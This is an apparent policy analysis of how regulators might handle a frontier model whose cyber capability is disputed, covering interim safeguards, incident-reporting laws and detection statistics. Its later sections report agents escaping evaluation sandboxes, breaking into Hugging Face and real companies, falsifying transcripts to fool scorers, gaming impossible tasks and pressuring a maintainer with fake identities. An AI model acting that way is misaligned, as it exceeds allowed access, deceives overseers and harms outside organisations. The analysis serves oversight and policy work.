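By 1 September OpenAI had much better evidence about what Astra could do. Its most informative tests used widely deployed software. Staff gave the model a goal, the source code and some ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents. Experts supervised the tests for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas, because the threshold concerns what a model can do without human help.

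Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version, and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, it gained full control within 12 hours. A separate set of 22 targets was modelled on software used in OpenAI's own systems, and nearly all of them had previously unknown flaws. Astra succeeded on ten of these targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one.

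OpenAI also found a reason to distrust Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to gain access.

The outside evidence was less clear. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges that Irregular gave it in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The difference from OpenAI's results may come from the targets, the time allowed or the tools.

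OpenAI's account of its expert-led tests describes one browser and one operating system, so a careful sceptic could still have doubted on 1 September that Astra had broken into "many" hardened systems. OpenAI based the classification on all the evidence together, which seems reasonable.

The successful runs against the browser and the operating system took at most 53 hours in total. OpenAI also used the rest of the 25 days to strengthen and test protections, while it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. As a result, the final classification required few sudden changes, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

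### The argument for provisional classification

The case for treating Larch as above the threshold during the dispute has five premises:

1. If Larch is above the threshold and has only ordinary safeguards, somebody could use it to cause severe harm that nobody can undo.
2. If Larch is below the threshold and has the stronger safeguards, the result is blocked requests, delay and expense, which mostly end when the period does.
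3. A disputed test leaves a real chance that Larch is above, because testers may have failed to draw out its full ability.
4. The stronger safeguards would prevent a good part of the harm.
5. The maker controls the model and can produce evidence about it more easily than anyone else, so it should not benefit from leaving the question open.

The first four premises amount to a comparison of expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that Larch is above the threshold. Let *H* be the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent during the 90 days if it is, and *C* the loss they would cause if it isn't. Provisional classification is then the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If *H* is 99 times *C*, a probability above 1% is enough.

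Nobody knows *H* for Larch. It is much smaller than the worst imaginable attack, because somebody would have to attempt that attack within the 90 days and the safeguards would have to be what stopped it. The fourth premise is also hard for outsiders to check. A critical post about OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, released in July 2025, calls a claim to have put High-level security controls in place "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

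The main objection is that the rule over-classifies models and blocks harmless use. OpenAI tested the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex on difficult examples, chosen from borderline cases and past failures. Only 24.1% of the responses and 37.1% of the user prompts that the monitor flagged belonged to the categories it was supposed to catch. It should do better on ordinary traffic, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the company expected the measures to affect a very small portion of traffic. But the company deliberately accepted false alarms to miss fewer real threats.

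A test by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, shows the trade-off more directly. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Out of every hundred requests of each kind, Astra refused about 17 more harmful ones and about four more harmless ones than Sol did. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common each kind is, and harmless requests are surely far more common.

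The objection is strongest in cybersecurity, where it undermines the second premise. If Larch's safeguards stop a hospital's security team from testing a flaw in April, an attacker may use that flaw in May, and the damage will outlast the monitoring period.

Provisional ratings can also last indefinitely, because nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, and a rating with no end date is no longer an interim measure. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary High rating in biology as ChatGPT agent, again without definitive evidence. It was still treating new models as High in biology in February 2026, though the caution may have been right each time.

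Supporters of the rule can reply that these are reasons to apply it narrowly. Larch's maker can require some positive evidence before applying it, limit the extra safeguards to cyberattacks, give vetted defenders fuller access and set an end date. This reply is convincing for biology, where few people have a harmless need for the most dangerous information. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often need the same help, so how convincing it is depends on how quickly the maker can vet the defenders.

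### Conditions set by a public authority

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the conditions for their own models, but the European Commission proposed rules that would let it impose them. Its draft regulation of 12 March 2026 set out how it would evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act and conduct proceedings against their providers. Article 5(3) would have allowed it to order interim measures in response to serious risk, including keeping a model off the market.

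In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, Uuk (2026) identified two limits on the Commission's power to impose interim measures. The draft did not explicitly state that the measures could apply to a model already on the market, and it allowed them only before the Commission opened proceedings. Uuk supported the power but asked the Commission to resolve both issues, since investigations of complex models are likely to take a long time.

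If Larch were already on sale, its maker could argue that the Commission had acted too late to keep it off the market. If the Commission opened proceedings in March and the institute found something worse in April, the Commission could not respond with a new interim measure. The draft power was also aimed at serious risk in general, so a disputed classification alone would not have been enough to justify using it.

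The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, three days after OpenAI's first announcement about Astra. Article 1 of the text adopted by the European Commission covers evaluations, the choice of independent experts, and procedural safeguards in proceedings that may lead to a fine. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* adds details such as access to the file and limitation periods. Neither mentions interim measures. A scope article and a short summary could easily omit a single paragraph, so they do not show whether the Commission kept, changed or dropped the power in Article 5(3).

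## Enhanced reporting

Larch's maker must send the institute a report every two weeks until 30 May. How much those reports add depends on what the maker would have to report anyway. Developers of the most capable models already have reporting duties in the European Union and California, and will soon have them in New York and Illinois. Most of these duties concern incidents, and a dispute over what Larch can do may last 90 days without an incident.

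### What developers must already report

The European rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) are in Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). California's are in Senate Bill 53, whose reporting section Counsel Stack reproduces. New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Illinois's are in Senate Bill 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) lists the deadlines, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the core duties.

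| | First report of an incident | Follow-up | Without an incident | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | At least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Records of tests and safeguards, on request | AI Office and national authorities |
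| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | Amended report, optional | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | Amended report, optional | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
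| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | – | Regular summaries of risk from internal use; yearly outside audit from 2028 | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

In Europe, California and New York, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, though they define this differently. Under the European code and the New York act, a well-founded suspicion is enough. In California, the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a developer that suspected an incident but was still investigating could argue that it had not yet discovered one.

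The American laws also define an incident narrowly. New York recognises four kinds:

- somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

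A catastrophic risk here means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Illinois act uses the same figures. New York's legislature wrote in its findings that prompt reporting helps the government monitor effectively if advanced capabilities emerge. But only the fourth kind of incident could alert the state to a capability before that capability had hurt anyone.

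The other regular document is the transparency report, which New York requires when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. It summarises the developer's risk assessments and their results. But Larch's maker has agreed not to change Larch during the 90 days, so it would have no new report to publish until the dispute was over.

The three-monthly summaries are more promising, because they don't depend on harm or a release. A developer can also propose a different interval. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* points out that the developer can specify any reasonable schedule in California. In New York, the state office has to agree to it. A developer could offer New York a summary every two weeks while a classification was in dispute, but that clause doesn't let the office demand one. The summaries also cover only internal use, so they would miss everything that Larch's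 customers do.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, relies on Risk Reports, in which the company argues how much risk its models pose. These are more useful in a dispute over classification than any incident report, because the company has to connect its evidence to a conclusion even when nothing has gone wrong. Critics can also check the argument, which is how METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey in May. But a Risk Report is still the developer's case for its own model, so others also need the raw results so that they could build the opposite case.

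Until recently, companies had promised to tell governments little. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, and Google DeepMind aimed to share information about a model it judged to pose a material, unmitigated risk to public safety. Both promises applied only if the developer itself concluded that its model met the condition. If Larch's maker had made the same promises, it would have had nothing to report on 1 March, because it thinks Larch is below the threshold.

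### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. None of the rules in the table was written for an AI agent reading Australian health records, and New York's and Illinois's were not yet in force. If all of them had applied and the access had counted as an incident under each, whether OpenAI reported late would depend on when in August it found out.

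| Deadline | Due if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Due if it learned on 31 August | The report of 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, serious cyber breach (5 days) | 6 August | 5 September | 5 to 35 days late |
| EU, breach of duties protecting fundamental rights (15 days) | 16 August | 15 September | On time only if OpenAI learned on or after 26 August |
| California (15 days) | 16 August | 15 September | On time only if OpenAI learned on or after 26 August |
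| New York and Illinois (72 hours) | 4 August | 3 September | 7 to 37 days late |

The shorter deadlines for disrupted infrastructure, deaths and imminent danger would not have applied to an incident in which somebody read files. After a first report on 10 September, the European code would have required an update by 8 October if the incident was still unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

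The hypothetical assumes that the access counted as an incident, which is doubtful. Opening files injures nobody, so under New York's definition it would qualify only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way the act describes. The same is probably true in California, because New York's reporting section follows California's almost word for word. Without that assumption, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the access under either law.

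Even a prompt report might not have reached the Australian government. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but Australia is not on that list. New York's office can send them at its discretion to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign one.

At least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew, so no reporting deadline had started yet. A shorter deadline can't reduce a delay in detection. If somebody misused Larch on 1 March and its maker took as long as OpenAI did, the institute would hear of it on 24 May, six days before it had to decide.

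The terms of Larch's monitoring period could address some of this in advance. The maker could agree to report any access by Larch to a system outside an approved list within 72 hours of first suspecting it, even if no one was harmed, and to tell the system's owner at the same time. These terms would cover harmless access, which the rules in the table mostly leave out, although some of those rules have shorter deadlines. They would be far too burdensome for every model on the market, but they would apply to only one model for 90 days.

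### What the reports should contain

The institute wants to know which side of the threshold Larch is on, so new test results are the most useful thing it can receive. It needs the failures as well as the successes, and the tools, number of attempts and computing power used for each, because a failure after only two attempts is weak evidence. Under the European code, the AI Office can ask for a detailed description of a developer's evaluations. During a monitoring period, the developer should send this description without waiting for a request.

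The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. It asks for near-miss data only as part of a report on a serious incident to which the near misses seem connected, so a month of near misses without a serious incident would produce no report. That is a poor arrangement for a model whose capabilities are in dispute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other people's systems without authorisation. If a firewall stops a similar attempt, nobody is harmed, but the attempt is still evidence of what the model will try and how far it can get.

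Attempts at misuse also belong in the report, including those the safeguards blocked, because they show what attackers want from Larch and whether they think it is worth trying again. Changes to Larch's tools or safeguards belong there too. A new debugging tool can make the model more capable, and a stricter filter can increase the number of blocked requests even when attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

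These counts mean little without the total number of uses. Twelve attempts at misuse in 4,000 sessions is a rate of 0.3%, but in 400,000 sessions it is 0.003%. The report should also give the number of uses that a person or an automated system checked, separately from the total. If the detectors screened only a tenth of the sessions, the count of twelve leaves out any attempts in the rest.

Larch's third report might look like this, with invented figures. It covers 29 March to 11 April and reaches the institute on 12 April.

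- Model. Larch's weights have not changed since 1 March.
- Tests. The maker ran Larch against the agreed set of 20 well-defended systems with a new scaffold, making ten attempts at each. Larch broke into five, up from three in the second report. Full logs of all 200 attempts are attached.
- Use. Customers ran 412,000 sessions. The detectors screened 409,000 and missed 3,000 during an outage on 2 April. Staff read 1,150.
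- Blocked requests. The detectors blocked requests in 640 sessions. After review, staff judged 210 to be real attempts at misuse and 430 to be false alarms.
- Misuse. Of the 210 attempts, 190 came from one stolen customer account, which the maker closed on 7 April.
- Near misses. On 4 April an agent running Larch tried four times to reach an outside network. The block held.
- Incidents. None known.
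- Changes. On 6 April the maker made the detectors less sensitive, to reduce false alarms. On 8 April it gave 11 customers a new debugging tool.
- Open questions. The maker does not yet know why the agent tried to reach the network.

Under the American laws in the table, "None known" would not have required an incident report. The entry on tests is the most relevant to the dispute. Larch has gone from three systems to five without any change to its weights, so the improvement probably comes from the scaffold, though the extra attempts may also have helped. To find out, the institute can ask the maker to repeat the test with the old scaffold and the same ten attempts.

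The figures on use are easier to misread. Suppose the second report gave 900 sessions with blocked requests out of 300,000 screened, and the rate has since fallen from 0.30% to 0.16%. The maker also made the detectors less sensitive halfway through the fortnight, which alone could explain the fall, but it might present the fall as a sign that its vetting is working. Without the entry on changes, the institute could not know that the detectors had changed. It should now ask the maker to run the old detector settings over the stored sessions from after 6 April and count again.

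### Records and outside checks

The maker can meet that request only if it still has the sessions. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission wants providers to document relevant information before an incident occurs, because this information is often scattered and easily lost or overwritten by the time they learn of the incident.

Anthropic retains data for Fable 5 for 30 days, which is long enough to investigate most things a detector flags the same day but short for a dispute. Under the same limit, Larch's maker would have deleted the 1 March sessions by the end of the month, and the institute could not have gone back to them when the April results raised a new question. OpenAI learned of the Medicare access at least 44 days after it happened. If OpenAI had kept its only record of the agent's actions for just 30 days, that record would have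 been gone by then.

The longer retention rules generally cover documents about a model's use rather than the sessions themselves. Signatories of the European code keep their information on a serious incident for at least five years. In New York, a developer that redacts part of a published document has to keep the full text for five years. A monitoring period needs a rule for the raw session records, and the simplest is that the developer deletes nothing from the 90 days until somebody has decided the dispute and any appeal is over.

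Customers can fairly object to this. A hospital that uses Larch to check its software, for example, may not want the maker to keep a copy of its code on its servers until the summer, because somebody could steal it. The maker could reduce this risk by keeping every flagged session, a random sample of the rest, and only basic details of the others. The sample has to be random, and it should be large enough for the institute to test its own ideas as well as the maker's.

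Records should show how the model worked as well as what it produced. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the testing of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The booking may be correct, he said, but someone who doesn't examine every step may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. For Larch, a table of successes and failures might not show that one attempt failed only because the test network crashed, or that another succeeded because somebody had left a password in a file.

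Someone outside the company then has to use the records, and the European code reasonably describes what this takes. It defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and its account of reproducibility includes giving the AI Office the test data, code, environment and elicitation methods. After the report arrives, the institute could pick five of Larch's 20 tests, rerun them, and read 100 random sessions from the stored sample. If the results match the report, the institute can put more trust in the parts it had no time to check.

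Illinois will have a formal version of this from 2028, when large developers must undergo a yearly independent audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, they must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use plus five years. The state also receives the redacted version. A yearly audit would miss most 90-day periods, and if Larch's maker had redacted the test results, the state could judge the model no better than the public could.

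The threat of penalties can also make reports more reliable. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, failing to comply with their own published frameworks. New York could therefore enforce enhanced reporting indirectly, though its legislature may not have intended this. If a company promised in its framework to report every two weeks on any disputed model, missing a report would be a violation. Companies may be slower to make such promises as a result.

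### Who reads the reports

A report is useful only if its recipient can understand it and is free to act on it. In the United States, the obvious recipient would be the government's testing centre, a division of the Commerce Department that was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

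Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that officials could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Whatever the reason for the centre's silence, it is a problem when a classification is disputed, because the other side can't see what the centre concluded or why. The centre may be reading everything it receives carefully, but if it decided that Larch was below the threshold, the institute would have to take its word for it.

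Britain's AI Security Institute has more money but may have less access to new models. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither company had replied to Kelly's request for confirmation. A senior US official defended the request as standing policy for new models from American companies. The request delays the institute's access but does not ban it. Once a model is on sale, the institute can presumably use it as a customer, but only with safeguards in place, and its testers need a version without them.

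A delay of a few weeks, which would be an annoyance in ordinary testing, could ruin a monitoring period. Suppose that on 1 April another government asks Larch's maker to stop sharing the model until that government's experts have finished with it. The institute, which started the dispute, would then have to assess the last four reports without being able to rerun any tests. The terms agreed on 1 March should therefore guarantee the institute access to the disputed version until 30 May, though a determined government could probably still block it.

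The White House has relied more on auditors the companies hire themselves. In the Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, the heads of six companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

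On 3 December the administration and the companies set deadlines for some of these measures. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they would put internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance by the same date.

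If Larch's maker were one of the signatories and the dispute began in March 2027, it would already have an auditor under contract, which could save weeks. But under the accord, the auditor judges whether the company's controls work, and they can work well even if the company has misjudged whether the model crosses a threshold. The auditor also reports to the board committee. None of the dates announced in December is for sending anything to the government, and the administration had not said by November how it would monitor the companies' compliance. So the accord may produce better internal reports, but the institute would see them only if the maker chose to share them.

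The public will see even less, because incident reports to California are exempt from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions shared with state lawmakers and the governor may have trade secrets removed. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without names. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full account of how Larch broke into five systems would help others do the same. During a monitoring period, the number of systems, the number of sessions and the date of each report could still be made public without helping an attacker much.

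### Whether more reports would bury the reader

An agency with $10 million and no permanent head might struggle to handle more reports. Developers worried about fines could report every trivial event to protect themselves, and a less honest developer might bury a bad result deep in a long report. A company can also claim later that the government knew about anything it reported, even if no one there had read it.

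The volume of reports is manageable if enhanced reporting applies only to disputed models. Larch produces six reports in 90 days. If ten models a year are in dispute, that rate would produce 60 reports. A specialist who needs three working days to check each one would spend 180 days on them, less than a full working year. Specialists are hard to hire, and rerunning tests would take more people and a lot of computing power, but a modest agency could afford to have the reports checked.

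Existing rules include some useful ways to keep reporting manageable. Under the European code, a developer can cover several similar incidents in one report, and the level of detail should match their severity. California and New York can each accept a report made under an equivalent federal standard, so a developer wouldn't have to write the same account three times. New York also charges large developers for the cost of running its office, so the state has a way to pay more people to read reports as the number grows.

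Larch's reports could be even easier to read. If each one has the same nine entries as the specimen, starts with what has changed since the last report, and puts the logs in an attachment, the institute can tell in ten minutes whether it needs the other three days. A bad result would also be harder to hide, because the number of systems Larch broke into would always be in the same place.

Better reports won't help if the government receives them and does nothing, so it also needs a duty to respond. The institute could be required to answer each report in writing within a week, by accepting it, asking for more, or explaining how it has changed the institute's view of Larch. If no answer to the third report had arrived by 19 April, the maker and everyone else involved would know that nobody was assessing the evidence, and would have six weeks left to find somebody to assess it.

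## What a period without incidents shows

Suppose all six of Larch's reports have "None known" under incidents. On 30 May, the maker argues that 90 days without a known incident show Larch is below the threshold. How much this should change the institute's mind depends on how many incidents Larch would have caused by then if it were above the threshold, and how many of them anyone would have noticed.

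### The detection formula

Here, a "telling" incident is one that looks like the work of a model above the threshold, such as a break-in to a well-defended system. If a model above the threshold causes telling incidents at a rate *r*, and somebody notices a share *d* of them, the expected number of noticed incidents in a period of length *T* is *rdT*.

To find the chance of seeing none, divide the period into *n* short, equal slices. The chance of a noticed incident in any one slice is about *rdT*/*n*, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − *rdT*/*n*) multiplied by itself *n* times. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

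P(none noticed, if the model is above) = exp(−*rdT*)

where exp is the exponential function. The formula assumes that incidents occur independently of one another and at a steady rate.

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability that Larch is above the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the institute gave this on 1 March, and assume for now that a model below the threshold never causes a telling incident. After a period in which nobody has noticed one, the probability is

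*p* × exp(−*rdT*) / [*p* × exp(−*rdT*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose the institute initially put the probability that Larch is above the threshold at 30%. It expects that, if Larch is above the threshold, it would cause one telling incident a month, and that people would notice half of these incidents. After 30 days without a noticed incident, *rdT* is 0.5, and exp(−0.5) is about 0.61. The numerator is 0.3 × 0.61, or 0.18, and the denominator is 0.18 + 0.7, so the probability has fallen to about 21%. The table gives the results for this incident rate and two lower ones, assuming in each case that people notice half of the incidents.

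| Telling incidents, if Larch is above | After 30 days | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 21% | 9% | 0.1% |
| One in ten months | 29% | 27% | 19% |
| One in ten years | 30% | 30% | 29% |

If incidents would come monthly, waiting works fairly well. If they would come once every ten months, 90 quiet days barely change the institute's view, and another 90 would only bring the probability down to 24%. It would take 30 months to reach the 9% that the first row shows after three months. Developers write their critical thresholds with disasters in mind, which belong in the bottom row.

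One way round this is to count near misses, such as an agent's failed attempts to reach an outside network, which should happen far more often than successful attacks. But the more ordinary the event, the less safe it is to assume that a weaker model would never cause it.

Even a model with modest skills can cause serious incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations during tests by exploiting weak passwords and access points that required no login. The models found no complex flaws.

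Suppose Larch would also cause incidents of this kind if it were below the threshold, at half the monthly rate it would if it were above. Ninety days without a noticed incident would then lower the probability that it is above the threshold from 30% to 17%, instead of to 9%. If people noticed exactly one incident in that time, the probability would be 29%, almost unchanged, because one noticed incident is about as likely in either case. The expected number of noticed incidents is 1.5 if Larch is above the threshold and 0.75 if it is below.

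### Counting runs instead of days

Days are a crude measure of exposure, because a model that handles 400,000 sessions in a fortnight has had many more chances to cause harm than one that handles 400. The institute can count sessions or test runs instead. If each run has the same chance *q* of producing an incident, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The largest *q* that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and use it as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval when no incidents have occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

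If the institute reads 100 random sessions and finds no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, the 412,000 sessions that Larch's customers ran in the fortnight of its third report would include more than 12,000 cases of misuse. The detectors screened 409,000 of those sessions. Had they flagged nothing, the upper limit on the rate would have been about one case in 136,000 sessions, or one in 68,000 if the detectors miss half. Both figures assume that sessions are independent, but 190 of the 210 attempts at misuse in that fortnight came from one stolen account, so the number of attackers matters more than how often each one logged in.

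Figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how easily a small sample can miss dangerous behaviour. In July 2026 AISI ran a cyber evaluation 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve it.

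At that rate, someone who watched only ten runs would have had about a 42% chance of seeing nothing wrong (112/122 to the tenth power). Ten clean runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. A tester would need about 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident.

The rate also differs widely between models. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs by Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 by the other five models combined. A set of ten runs would have contained no unsanctioned action about 10% of the time for Mythos 5 and about 75% of the time for Sol. The other five models may be no safer than Sol, because by the rule of three their common rate could still be nearly 7%, more than twice the rate observed in Sol.

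AISI's conditions made misbehaviour more likely. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

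Unsanctioned actions may be much less likely in ordinary use. OpenAI tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure during a cyber evaluation, and found that this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. That was a different test, but if AISI's rate fell as much, an unsanctioned action would occur about once in 1,220 runs, and testers would need about 3,700 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. The lower rate is good for customers, but it also means that a month of ordinary use without incidents is weak evidence about what the same model would do if somebody removed its safeguards.

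### How much goes unnoticed

The value of one half for *d* was a guess. The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that the true value can be lower and that it depends on people as well as software.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents had access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. They saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after Artifactory failed under the load, responders found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They closed the routes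 they knew of, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Agents found a new way out the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Hugging Face had known of the attack for at least four days when OpenAI, after another internal alert, found evidence on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

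OpenAI's tools had therefore picked up activity of this kind two weeks before the attack. The next stage failed because the people responsible for incident response did not understand what the messages between agents meant. For Larch, *d* is the product of several such stages. If the software flags 90% of telling incidents, staff recognise 70% of those, and 80% of the resulting warnings reach somebody who can act, then *d* is only about 50%, even though each stage succeeds at least 70% of the time.

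Anthropic's three incidents went unnoticed for longer. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. By the next day it had found the three break-ins, which involved six runs. The earliest dated from April, so at least 85 days had passed, nearly the whole length of Larch's monitoring period. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything either. Nobody was hiding the records during those months, but nobody had looked at them closely enough. (OpenAI's access to the Australian Medicare files also went undetected for at least 44 days.)

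AISI did better, containing its incident within about an hour of discovering it. But the agents' behaviour had begun three days earlier, and the alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent that hadn't used Tor might have continued for longer. AISI learned the full extent of the incident only by reviewing all 122 runs afterwards.

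A stronger model may also be better at hiding what it does. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises studying the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

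The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they also worked out how to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated had been altered in places to show a different command from the one the agent had run. Every case METR found was small and obvious. The agents said they were trying to fool the scorer rather than human investigators, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler tampering.

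METR's inquiry shows how hard it is to raise *d* after the fact. The transcripts were too long for its three investigators to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. The copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. METR saw no sign that the copies had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The inquiry focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

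For Larch, the institute should therefore estimate *d* for a model above the threshold. If the maker tests its detectors on a weaker model and finds that they catch half of all incidents, half is probably too high an estimate. Uncertainty about *d* also matters. Suppose the institute thinks *d* is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The average is still 50%, but at one telling incident a month, 90 days without a detected incident lower the probability that the model is above the threshold from 30% to 15%, rather than to the 9% expected if *d* were known to be 50%. The drop is smaller because poor detection becomes a more likely explanation for the lack of detected incidents.

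### Why a dangerous model may cause no incidents

Larch may have an ability that nobody uses. Its customers during the period are hospitals and software companies that the maker has vetted, and they have little reason to ask for an attack on a power grid. The interim conditions make incidents rarer still. If vetting and the loss of network access reduce the rate from one incident a month to one in ten months, the second row of the table applies instead of the first. After 90 days without an incident, the institute's probability that Larch has the ability is then 27% instead of 9%. The better the interim conditions protect the public, the less anyone can infer from a lack of incidents. The maker therefore can't fairly cite that lack as a reason to lift the conditions, because they may have prevented incidents.

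A model can also behave differently when it takes its situation to be a test. In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, which was false. The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 came to recognise that it was attacking a real company and carried on in all four of its runs.
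- Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a booby-trapped software package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

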